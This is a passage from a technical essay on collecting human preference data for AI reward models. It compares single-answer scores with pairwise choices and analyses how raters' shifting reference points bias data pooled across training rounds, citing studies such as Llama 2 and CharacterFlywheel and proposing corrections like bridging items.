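*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) came closest to testing joint and separate evaluation on AI text. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined the judgments of three workers for each format, then checked whether the second group had chosen the answer that the first group scored higher.

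| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer preferred in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the choices only | 17.5% |
| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs, but in most of these cases one format produced a tie. When both produced a preference, the preferences were opposite about a third of the time.

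Different people also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side had a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table in the same way gives 40.6 + 0.5 × 45 = 63.1%, so scores agreed with choices about as well as one worker's choices agreed with other workers' choices. This makes the headline figure much less striking. Format may still have an effect, because the comparison between scores and choices combined three workers on each side, which should have reduced the noise and raised the agreement.

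In a further test, described in an appendix, Bansal and colleagues had annotators see both answers and score each from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the order of these scores disagreed with the order when each answer was scored alone. The scale was the same, so this is better evidence than a comparison of scores with choices. Bansal and colleagues think annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers. However, the researchers do not report how many of the disagreements were ties, or how often a second set of single scores would have disagreed with the first, so some or even most of the 58% could be ordinary inconsistency.

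Their examples conflict on which qualities count for more when answers are compared in pairs. The abstract describes a case where annotators gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when they compared two. In an example in the main text, annotators who compared answers preferred the denser one, while those who scored answers singly penalised it. Hsee's theory would be more useful if someone first measured which qualities of a chatbot's answer are hard to judge alone, then tested whether those qualities count for more in pairs.

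The choice of format can also affect which model seems best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores for single answers and another on its choices between answers. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, using both formats. The table shows the gain in win rate over an answer picked at random.

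| Reward model trained on | Judges chose between answers | Judges scored answers singly |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices looked about twice as good as training on scores when the judges made choices, but had no advantage when they gave scores. A developer who trains and evaluates on pairs could therefore overestimate how much better a user will find a single answer.

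### Small differences in a pair

In a pair, each answer becomes a reference point for the other, which can make minor differences seem important. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open-weight language models as judges. They took pairs of answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

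They also made pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs when they scored the answers singly, but called only 2% to 7% a tie when they compared them. Equal scores are correct because the instructions told the judges to consider only the formatting. But a judge who gives most answers the same score will also miss real differences. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both answers the same score in 57% of pairs when it scored them singly. Developers therefore have to choose between a format that exaggerates small differences and one that hides them, at least with these judges. People may react differently to an assertive tone than these judges do.

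### Agreement between experts and over time

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better matched comparison of the two formats, though on paintings instead of AI outputs. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting each judged 50 works on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5, then compared paintings in pairs after a two-day break.

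Some experts were much more generous than others, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65, even though all could consult sample paintings for each score throughout the task. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time. Pairwise comparison removes the differences in generosity, as expected from the algebra.

The experts also agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in how experts use the scale. Differences in generosity alone can't explain it, because W compares rankings, and adding a point to all of an expert's scores leaves that expert's ranking unchanged. A more likely reason is that each expert had only five possible scores for 50 paintings, which produces many ties.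 Each painting also appeared in about 24 pairs but received only one score per quality from each expert. Shifts in an expert's standard during the session could also have contributed, but the study did not measure them.

A fairer comparison converts the scores into choices for the same pairs. All five experts still agreed more often when they compared the paintings directly, on 42.4% of pairs compared with 28.7% for the converted scores. They had already seen every painting by then, which may have helped.

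The higher agreement took much more time to get. The experts spent about 108 hours comparing pairs and 7 hours giving scores. When they saw some pairs again later in the task, they repeated their earlier judgment 78% to 93% of the time.

Ordinary users' choices can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

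| Original choice | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the remaining 32% may have become ties, since participants could also answer "about the same". The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable, though they plausibly are. The researchers tested their reward models only on pairs with a strong preference, which gives cleaner labels but leaves out close comparisons.

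The re-test doesn't show why people changed their minds. They may have read more carefully the second time, or had other answers fresh in mind. The changes would also fit Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that people often form preferences on the spot. Whatever the reason, a shared reference point cancels only within one sitting. If a rater weighs the answers' qualities differently on Thursday than on Monday, the choice can change too.

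### The case for collecting both

Side-by-side comparison removes the rater's reference point, but it also removes information about the overall level of quality. If a chatbot gives two dangerous answers to a medical question, the rater can pick the less dangerous one, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. The developer can't tell from the label that neither answer was fit to send. Comparing poems only with poems and tax advice only with tax advice also can't show which the model does worse. If each comparison uses answers from a single round, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved from one round to the next.

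A "both are bad" button recovers some of this information. But the rater has to decide what counts as bad, which is an absolute judgment, and a run of strong answers could make them press the button more often. Any measure of the overall level needs a standard from outside the pair.

Zhao and colleagues combine the formats, using paired comparisons to order the paintings and scores to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale. For each category and quality, their fixed points were up to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. Two statistical methods then gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. The smaller difference is only limited evidence that the scores are accurate, because both methods used the same fixed points, which would pull their results together even if the scores were wrong. The experts' agreement could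 also reflect a shared reference point, since they had all studied the same sample paintings. A different set might have moved all their scores in the same direction.

Even so, there is a good case for adding some single scores. They took only about 6% of the experts' time, and they measure how good an answer is on its own, which no number of pairs can do. They are better than pairs for deciding whether an answer is acceptable, provided the developer keeps the context in which raters score consistent. Pairs are better for choosing between two similar answers, especially when one omits something important that raters would miss if they saw that answer alone. When a program can check the answer, as with code or arithmetic, it can do the single scoring without a rater.

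Asking for two scores underneath each pair would take little extra work, but these may differ from scores for answers seen alone, judging by Bansal and colleagues' 58% figure. Zhao and colleagues' order is safer. Their raters score single answers first and compare pairs after a break, so the comparison can't influence the scores. A developer could also have different people do the scoring and the comparing, with a second group of scorers repeating the single scores on a sample of answers. If scores and choices disagreed more often than the two sets of scores did, the format would be a likely cause.

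## Pooling preference data across training rounds

Developers who train a model over several rounds usually add each round's judgments to the earlier ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a "preference oracle" supplies the labels and the developer refits the reward model on every comparison so far. The oracle's standard stays the same in every round, but human raters' standards may change because they see better answers each time. If their reference point rises as the policy improves, pooled ratings will understate the policy's progress.

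### Why developers keep old judgments

Human judgments are expensive, and reward models improve with more of them. *Llama 2* reports that Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons for the model, and that the reward models' accuracy was still rising with the amount of data. Meta also mixed in comparisons from public datasets and saw no harm.

Older rounds also contain kinds of answers that the newest model rarely gives. A reward model trained only on polished answers may not recognise a bad one if the policy goes wrong during training. Meta had a related problem with its fine-tuning data. It trained the third version of its chat model only on the best answers from the second version, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

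Some developers pool much more widely. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with preference pairs from over 40 public sources and trained reward models on 26 million of them. Both people and language models labeled pairs. The team decided against scoring single answers because they thought it impractical to hold people and models to a shared standard.

### Three rounds of absolute ratings

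Suppose a developer runs three training rounds, and the average quality of the outputs is 2 in the first, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. In each round, raters score one output a point below the average and one a point above it. Their reference point R is the round's average. The ratings follow y = a + q − wR, where q is the output's quality, w is the weight on the reference point, and a is set so that the rating is 4 when q and R are both 4.

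| Round | Quality | Rating if w = 0 | Rating if w = 0.5 | Rating if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Slope of rating on quality | | 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

With w = 1, every round produces the same two ratings, a 3 and a 5. A developer who tracks the average rating would see no progress, although the average quality has tripled. An output of quality 3 gets a 5 in the first round and a 3 in the second.

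The last row gives the slope of the best straight line through all six points. It should be 1, because one more point of quality is worth one more point of rating to any rater within a round. The slope falls when the developer pools the rounds, and the general formula shows by how much:

slope = Cov(y, q) / Var(q) = 1 − w × Cov(R, q) / Var(q)

R is the average quality of the round, and the outputs' deviations from that average sum to zero within each round. Cov(R, q) is therefore just the variance of the round averages, so:

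slope = 1 − w × (variance between rounds / total variance)

In the example, the variance between rounds is 2.67 and the variance within each round is 1, so the share between rounds is 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.73. The slope is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 when w = 1, and 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 when w = 0.5.

The bias grows as the model improves, and there would be none if the model did not improve. After six rounds with the same two-point steps, 92% of the variance would be between rounds, and the slopes would be 0.54 for w = 0.5 and 0.08 for w = 1.

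R does not have to match the current round exactly. If raters' expectations always trailed the policy by two points, every rating would rise by the same amount and the slope would not change. If R rose only half as fast as quality, that would have the same effect as halving w.

Raters also don't need to remember earlier rounds to apply a higher standard. The contrast effect in the grant interviews almost vanished overnight, but raters in round three see only round-three outputs, so they could form the higher standard anew each session. If w were 0.25 or 0.45, the values from the interview studies, the pooled slope in the three-round example would be 0.82 or 0.67. With assimilation, at a w of −0.25, the slope would be 1.18 and the ratings would exaggerate the model's progress.

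A developer can restore the slope to 1 by fitting a separate constant for each round, but the constants would also absorb real progress. When w = 1, the ratings are identical to those that raters with a fixed standard would give a model that never improved. The developer needs information from outside these ratings to tell the two cases apart.

### Accuracy, style and thumbs

Reward models learn from many features of an answer, and pooling affects these features unequally, which can distort how they rank outputs. If pooling shrank the value of every feature equally, it would do little harm, because the reward model would still rank outputs correctly and the developer could rescale its scores.

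Suppose quality is the sum of accuracy and style. Accuracy is 2, 4 and 6 in the three rounds and is the same for both outputs in a round, while style is −1 for one output and +1 for the other. The totals are the same as before. With w = 1, the rating is always 4 plus the style score, so the reward model learns to reward style and ignore accuracy. With w = 0.5, it learns that a point of accuracy counts as much as half a point of style. A policy trained on these scores would give up a point and a half of accuracy to gain one point of style.

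Accuracy would normally vary within rounds too, which would give the reward model some evidence of its value. But the model would still undervalue whatever improved most from round to round.

Thumbs-up data have the same problem. If users expect more as a system improves, the share of outputs they approve can stay flat. Suppose w = 1 and users in the three-round example click "up" for anything that feels like a 4 or more. They approve half of the outputs in every round. Outputs of quality 3 get a thumbs up in the first round and a thumbs down in the second, and outputs of quality 5 get a thumbs up in the second and a thumbs down in the third. In the pooled data, both have a 50% approval rate, so a model trained to predict clicks would predict the same rate for both.

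*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried several models of user behaviour and kept two to help select answers for further training. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation, and the other whether the user will react with a thumbs up. If such a model learns from clicks on several versions of the chatbot, its accuracy depends on users applying the same standard to all of them.

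### Pairs within a round and between rounds

Within each round of the example, the better output scores 2 points higher whatever w is. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, raters prefer it about 88% of the time in every round. Comparisons within a round therefore avoid the bias in the pooled slope, but they don't show how much better one round's outputs are than another's.

Suppose the reward model gave each output a separate score, with no parameters shared across outputs. Scores of 1 and 3 in the first round would fit the comparisons perfectly whether the third-round scores were 5 and 7, 1 and 3, or −5 and −3. If no comparison links two rounds, adding a constant to every score in one round doesn't change the fit, so the comparisons can't determine the offset between the rounds.

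Comparing outputs from different rounds can determine the offset. If raters chose 100 times between a first-round output of quality 3 and a third-round output of quality 5, the developer could estimate the 2-point gap with a standard error of about 0.3. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that reward models also learn scores more efficiently when comparisons connect more of the items.

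These gaps also occur within a round. Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt, so every prompt has its own free constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require the two answers to share a prompt. It shows that, under some assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which makes the better one easier to identify. But raters may find such comparisons harder to make.

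A reward model fills these gaps by extrapolating. It uses the same parameters for every answer, so if it learns from first-round comparisons that clear explanations are better, it will also score clear explanations higher in the third round. Extrapolation fails for qualities that never differ within a pair. In the accuracy and style example, the comparisons contain no information about accuracy, so the reward model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. That is still better than pooling absolute ratings with w = 1, from which it would learn that accuracy has no value.

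Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how well reward models compare answers to different prompts. They had six models score 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. People had rated the answers' helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order of the answers to each prompt but removed most of the information about which prompts had better answers. The average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. One of the Skywork models, which learned only from pairwise comparisons, had the largest fall. Its scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though its training had not directly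 constrained those differences. This is good evidence that extrapolation works within one dataset, but the experiment did not test it across training rounds.

In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on ratings of four answers to each of 5,239 prompts. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the rating differences between its answers, and another learned only the differences. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without averages ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, versus 75.3% for the other, but the answers it selected from a pool were 0.118 points worse.

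Absolute ratings can therefore give a reward model information that comparisons leave out, but a moving reference point corrupts that information. The researchers trained a third version on averages shuffled between prompts. Its selections were 0.111 points worse than those of the version with the correct averages, so wrong averages were about as bad as none. Systematic errors could be worse than shuffled ones, because a rising reference point lowers the ratings of later rounds in particular.

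An unidentified offset can matter when a developer uses a fixed threshold, though not when the developer only picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Nie and colleagues generate several answers to each prompt and keep the best one for fine-tuning only if its score exceeds a set value. If retraining the reward model shifts its scores, the same threshold may become stricter or more lenient.

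Some developers collect comparisons that link rounds. During Llama 2's development, Meta generated answers for each new batch with both the latest model and the previous one, partly to check that the new model was not worse. Since the two answers to a prompt came from different models, some pairs probably included one answer from each round's model. In those pairs, the same rater judged both answers in one sitting, so an additive shift in the rater's standard would cancel out.

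During development from version 2 to version 7, Nie and colleagues also had people compare each new version with the one before. The new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Between versions 3 and 7, the win rate against a fixed rival, GPT-4o, rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, four steps with a 52.5% win rate at each would raise 37.4% to about 47%, while four steps at 50.2% would raise it to only about 38%. A chain of comparisons can therefore link distant rounds, but an error of one or two points at each step adds up to a large error.

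### The margin in Llama 2's ranking loss

Raters for Llama 2 also said how much better their chosen answer was. Meta used these labels in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the logistic function and m is the margin, which depends on the label. Meta tried two sets of margins and compared them with the ordinary loss, where m is always zero. The table gives the margins and the reward model's accuracy, in percent, for each label.

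| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss without a margin is 0.13, and training hardly changes the scores. Adding a margin of 3 raises the loss to 1.31, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Because pairs with stronger labels get larger margins, the reward model learns larger score differences for them.

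The margin depends on the label, so it too can vary with the gaps a rater has recently seen. If a rater used to close pairs calls an answer "significantly better" instead of "better", the large margin rises from 2 to 3. If the reward model's scores for the two answers differ by 2 points, training would then push them apart about 46% harder, even though the answers are the same and the rater prefers the same one.

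The margin raised overall accuracy by half a point or less, so a developer who distrusts the labels loses little by leaving it out. Meta also found that the margin pushed scores towards the two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the amount of data grew. But Meta still used the labels to choose training data, keeping only pairs where the chosen answer was labeled "better" or "significantly better". If raters' idea of a large gap changes between rounds, the same pair could pass this filter in one round and fail in another.

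Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data it had, but for direct preference optimisation it mainly used the latest batches, because recent answers are more like those of the model being trained. Favouring recent batches would also limit the effect of any change in raters' preferences, although Meta did not do it for that purpose.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

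Llama 2's 14 weekly batches of preference data are one of the few detailed public records of how judgments change while a model improves. Over time, the share of "significantly better" labels fell and the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply. Meta attributes this to later models more often giving two equally good answers, which made it harder for raters to choose.

If raters choose "significantly better" less often in later rounds, a narrowing gap in quality between the answers is a more plausible explanation than a change in the raters' standard. A reference point that shifts both answers equally can't change the gap between them. If raters judge each gap against other recent gaps, or stretch the scale to fit a narrower range of quality, they should choose "significantly better" more often than they would on a fixed scale as the answers get closer. Either effect would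 mean that the actual gaps shrank by more than the labels suggest.

In prospect theory, a difference between two gains feels smaller than an equal difference between two losses. If answers improved faster than raters' expectations, more of them would count as gains, and raters could see less difference between two answers even if the gap in quality stayed the same. The labels aren't enough to rule this out.

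Meta also told annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to harder ones. Hard prompts could produce more near-ties if both answers fail, or fewer if only one does. The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens between the first and last batches, and longer answers may be harder to compare.

Meta reports that a reward model's scores for the answers fell from batch to batch, and takes this as evidence that the prompts had become harder. But pairwise training does not directly constrain how scores compare across different prompts. Meta also found that the scores agreed well overall with human ratings of single answers on a 7-point scale. This agreement makes the scores more credible, but it does not show that they are comparable between the first batch and the last.

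The raters changed as well. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, partly because Meta hired more annotators and partly because existing ones worked faster. Many of the later annotators may never have seen the first model's answers. New annotators could use the strength labels differently from the start, so the ratings could shift even if no individual rater's standard changed.

### CharacterFlywheel's reward models

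Nie and colleagues give more direct evidence on whether batches from different times are compatible. They trained four reward models, each on all the preference data collected up to a certain date, and tested each on four batches. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the model preferred the same answer as the annotators. The annotators in these tests judged answers in existing conversations.

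| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October 2024 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November 2024 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The reward models scored only slightly above chance on batches collected after their training data. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, while accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or improved slightly. The pattern was similar when annotators chatted with the characters themselves, but accuracy was lower, at 50% to 55% on later batches and 61% to 67% on the newest batch in the training data.

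Nie and colleagues conclude that the batches are compatible, and credit this to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. If later annotators had had opposite preferences to earlier ones in similar conversations, training on the later choices should have lowered accuracy on the old batches. The table is therefore evidence against a large reversal of preferences.

Comparisons between two answers can't show whether annotators became more demanding, because a higher standard for both answers cancels out. Batches would therefore look compatible however much the standard had risen. The reward models also had 70 billion parameters and may have been able to learn different preferences for different batches. If the December conversations differed from the September ones in topic or formatting, a reward model could use those differences to apply the December preferences only to the December conversations.

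The low accuracy on later batches is equally hard to interpret. Nie and colleagues point to a shift in the data distribution, particularly for live chats. Each new version produced different answers, and users brought new characters and conversations. Annotators' preferences might also have changed, but new material alone would be enough to lower the accuracy.

The developers also changed the questions they asked annotators when they added features, such as image generation, or wanted to fix particular failures. Version 12 used emoji far too often, so they changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data for the next three versions. Annotators who then marked down emoji may have been following the new guidelines rather than growing tired of emoji.

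Version 12 may also be an example of a preference that depends on what people are used to. An occasional emoji can make a chatbot seem friendly, but several in every message may be irritating. If so, comparisons collected when emoji were rare could teach a reward model to favour them too strongly. Nie and colleagues instead blame the version's poor results on overfitting, since one reward model preferred it to the previous version 70.7% of the time and another only 43.7%. Both explanations could be true, because a reward model can also overfit to a preference that used to be right.

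The trends in Meta's data could come from changes in the models, the prompts, the guidelines or the annotators. To isolate a change in the annotators' standards, Meta would have needed the same people to judge the same answers again in later rounds, under the same instructions. Developers can include a few such answers, called bridging items, in each batch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists annotator drift as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

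### Why speech researchers don't merge tests

Speech researchers are much stricter about pooling. Cooper states that researchers cannot combine datasets from separate mean opinion score tests because of the biases in such tests. She and Yamagishi therefore collected new ratings for their test of 187 systems instead of reusing the scores from the original contests. Another group did the same for 200 variants of Tacotron.

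Language model developers can worry less about pooling data partly because they mostly pool comparisons. Cooper describes a similar solution for speech, in which researchers take two ratings by the same listener and record only which sample scored higher. A model trained to predict these preferences was more robust to differences in the range of quality and could learn from several datasets at once.

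Both outputs in a pair should come from the same session. In the three-round example with w = 1, the first-round output of quality 3 got a 5, and the third-round output of quality 5 got a 3. A developer who paired these outputs using their stored scores would record the worse one as the winner.

### Giving less weight to old judgments

Another approach is to keep old comparisons but let them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of direct preference optimisation for preferences that change over time. They let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the date of the comparison, and aim to learn the current ones. Each comparison's loss has this weight:

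weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

T is the current time step and t is the step when the rater made the comparison. γ is between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 make old comparisons lose weight more slowly. In the main language model experiments, γ was 0.95, which halves a comparison's weight about every 13 steps.

Son and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, they spread comparisons over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the labels at first, and another with partly different preferences took over at step 51, 66 or 81. When the switch came at step 81, the new reward model supplied only 20% of the labels, but with γ at 0.95 those labels had about 65% of the total weight.

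The method predicted the new preferences much better than ordinary direct preference optimisation when the change came late and affected most of the labels, with a difference in accuracy of up to 20%. The two methods did about equally well when 70% or fewer of the labels changed. Discounting did no harm when nothing changed.

In another experiment, answers to opinion questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method reached over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change itself, made little difference.

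In these experiments, the researchers deliberately make large changes to which answer is better, and they know that the latest preferences are the right ones. It is much less clear that real raters change this much over a few months of annotation. Some trainers give agents policy-dependent feedback, which is a different problem because the standard changes with the agent's ability rather than with the date.

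Discounting would also do little to correct for a reference point that rises with the policy. With comparisons within rounds, the rise cancels anyway, so giving less weight to older comparisons wastes useful data. With absolute ratings, even heavy discounting leaves much of the bias. In the three-round example with w = 1, halving the weight of each earlier round raises the pooled slope only from 0.27 to 0.32. Cutting the weight to a tenth for each step back raises it to 0.69, but then the first round gets 1% of the third round's weight. Fitting a separate constant for each round restores the full slope of 1 and keeps all the ratings at full weight, though the developer still has to find the offsets between rounds another way.

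## Measuring and correcting shifts in the reference point

If a new model's ratings barely rise, the model may have improved little or its raters may have become more demanding. A developer can find out which by having the same outputs rated in more than one context, and can limit shifts in raters' standards in advance by controlling what raters see.

### Random order and hidden repeats

Giving each rater a separate random order takes very little effort and, as with the translation ratings described earlier, lets the influence of previous items average out. Each individual rating still contains the error, though, and random order can't make two sessions comparable if one has better outputs than the other. It also helps less when every rater must see the items in the same order, as judges do in a skating competition, an example given by Wang and Pananjady (2022) in *Modeling and Correcting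 Bias in Sequential Evaluation*.

Random order also makes the effect of earlier outputs easier to measure. In the updating rule described earlier, the reference point R moves a share λ of the way towards each new output. One extra point of quality therefore lowers the next rating by wλ and the one after that by wλ(1 − λ). Suppose a regression of ratings on the quality of the previous two outputs shows falls of 0.20 and 0.12 per point. The second fall is 0.6 times the first, so 1 − λ is 0.6 and λ is 0.4. Then w is 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5.

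This regression should leave out the rater's previous score. Slow drift in a rater's generosity then can't produce a false effect, because when outputs appear in random order, the drift is unrelated to the quality of the previous output. But the regression measures only the net effect of contrast and assimilation.

A hidden repeat is an item that the same rater judges twice without warning. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, where two annotators labelled 1,000 uses of a common phrase in research papers as annoying or legitimate. In each batch, 40 items from early in the annotator's order came back later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other 84%.

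A rater who gives the same item a different label the second time is inconsistent, but may still have a steady standard. At 76% agreement, about 10 of 40 repeated items change labels. If five change in each direction, the rater is noisy but has not drifted. If nine of the ten change in the same direction, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02), but eight of ten could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Forty repeats of a two-way label are therefore enough to detect only a large drift.

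Wang and Pananjady showed online workers ten circles, one at a time, and asked them to rate each circle's size among the ten on a scale from 1 (the smallest 10%) to 10 (the largest 10%). One group of 25 workers saw five large circles, then the same five in a new order. Their average rating fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second.

Hidden repeats fail if the rater recognises the item and repeats the old answer for consistency. They also don't reveal the cause of a drift, which could be tiredness or practice rather than a new reference point.

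### Estimating the reference weight

To estimate w directly, a developer can randomly assign raters to two groups that judge the same target outputs. One group sees them among weak outputs and the other among strong ones. In the equation y = a + q − wR, the quality q is the same for both groups, and so is the constant a on average. Only R differs, so:

w = fall in the average rating / rise in R

If the reference point R is the average quality of the surrounding outputs, the developer needs to know how much better the strong surrounding outputs are than the weak ones. The developer can't observe quality directly, but can have a third group of raters score all of these outputs in random order. These raters judge the strong and weak outputs against the same reference point on average, so it cancels when the developer subtracts the weak outputs' average rating from the strong outputs' average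 rating.

Suppose the target outputs average 5.7 when rated among weak outputs and 4.3 among strong ones, and the third group rates the strong outputs 4 points higher than the weak ones. The target average falls by 1.4 points, so the weight w is 1.4 / 4 = 0.35. If each target average has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.14 for the fall and 0.035 for w. If the strong and weak outputs were only 1 point apart, the standard error of w would be about 0.14, too large to tell a weight of 0.1 from one of 0.3. A larger gap gives a more precise estimate but makes the two contexts less like successive versions of a model.

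The circle experiment allows a similar calculation. One group saw the five smallest circles before the five largest, while the other saw the five largest both times. The last five circles had an average rating of 8.99 in the first group and 6.78 in the second, a difference of 2.21. The earlier circles had an average rank of 3 in the first group and 8 in the second, so w is roughly 2.21 / 5 = 0.44. But the instructions asked for a relative judgment, and perfect answers would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second, a difference of 2.5. The result shows how quickly people can adjust to a new set of items, but it is only weak evidence of how they give absolute ratings.

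The method assumes that the reference point has fully moved to the new context. If it has moved only halfway, the formula gives half the true w. This error matters little when correcting ratings from similar sessions, because the estimate still predicts how much those ratings shift. More seriously, an average can hide differences between raters. If half the raters have a w of 0.4 and half have a w of −0.4, the estimate is zero. The experiment also needs three groups of raters. Finally, a session of an hour or two can't reproduce the effect of using steadily better chatbots for a year.

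### Linking two rounds

The same target outputs can serve as bridging items between two rounds. Suppose the weak context was round 1 and the strong context was round 3.

| Outputs | Average rating in round 1 | Average rating in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging items | 5.7 | 4.3 | −1.4 |
| The round's own outputs | 3.7 | 6.3 | +2.6 |

The bridging items did not change, so the 1.4-point drop in their ratings measures how much stricter the ratings became. Adding 1.4 to every round-3 rating puts it on the round-1 scale. The new outputs then average 7.7, and the model has improved by 4 points instead of 2.6.

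The developer can make this correction without knowing w or R. If R is the average quality of each round's outputs, the same table also gives w, which is 1.4 divided by the rise in R on the linked scale: 1.4 / (2.6 + 1.4) = 0.35. Unlike the estimate from the experiment with random groups, this one includes the effects of everything that changed between the rounds, such as new raters or new guidelines.

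Bridging items understate the shift if raters remember their old scores and repeat them. If 30% of raters did this, the measured fall would be 0.98 instead of 1.4, and the developer would put the improvement at about 3.6 points. The developer could avoid this by using different raters in the second round, but the two groups would have to be alike in other respects. It could also use outputs that few people would remember, such as routine answers to common questions.

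Items can also become outdated. A correct answer about a tax rule becomes wrong when the rule changes, so its rating should fall even if the raters' standard stays the same. And if raters have come to want something new, such as cited sources, the old items will lose points for lacking it. Linking old and new ratings through these items then removes a real change in preference along with the change of scale.

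Adding one number to every rating assumes that the shift is the same for good and bad outputs. If raters have also stretched the scale, the bridging items need to cover a range of quality. Suppose a weak item falls from 4 to 2 and a strong one from 7 to 6. The line through these points is:

round-1 rating = 2.5 + 0.75 × round-3 rating

The line converts a round-3 rating of 4 to 5.5 and a rating of 6 to 7. It is unreliable for outputs much better than the best bridging item, which are the outputs a developer in a late round cares about most.

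The precision of the link between rounds depends on the number of items repeated. If the changes in individual items' ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the link has a standard error of 0.2 with 25 items and 0.1 with 100. Errors accumulate if the developer links each round only to the one before, so five links with a standard error of 0.2 each give a total standard error of about 0.45. Repeating some of the first round's items in every round avoids this, but long-serving raters are then more likely to remember those items.

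Pieper and Voran (2024) explain in *AlignNet* that many listening tests used to include a standard kind of distorted speech, partly so that researchers could align the scores of different tests. The practice has become uncommon, probably because this distortion sounds very unlike the flaws of current systems. Pieper and Voran add that standard items always use up part of a test's budget.

### Removing the influence of earlier items

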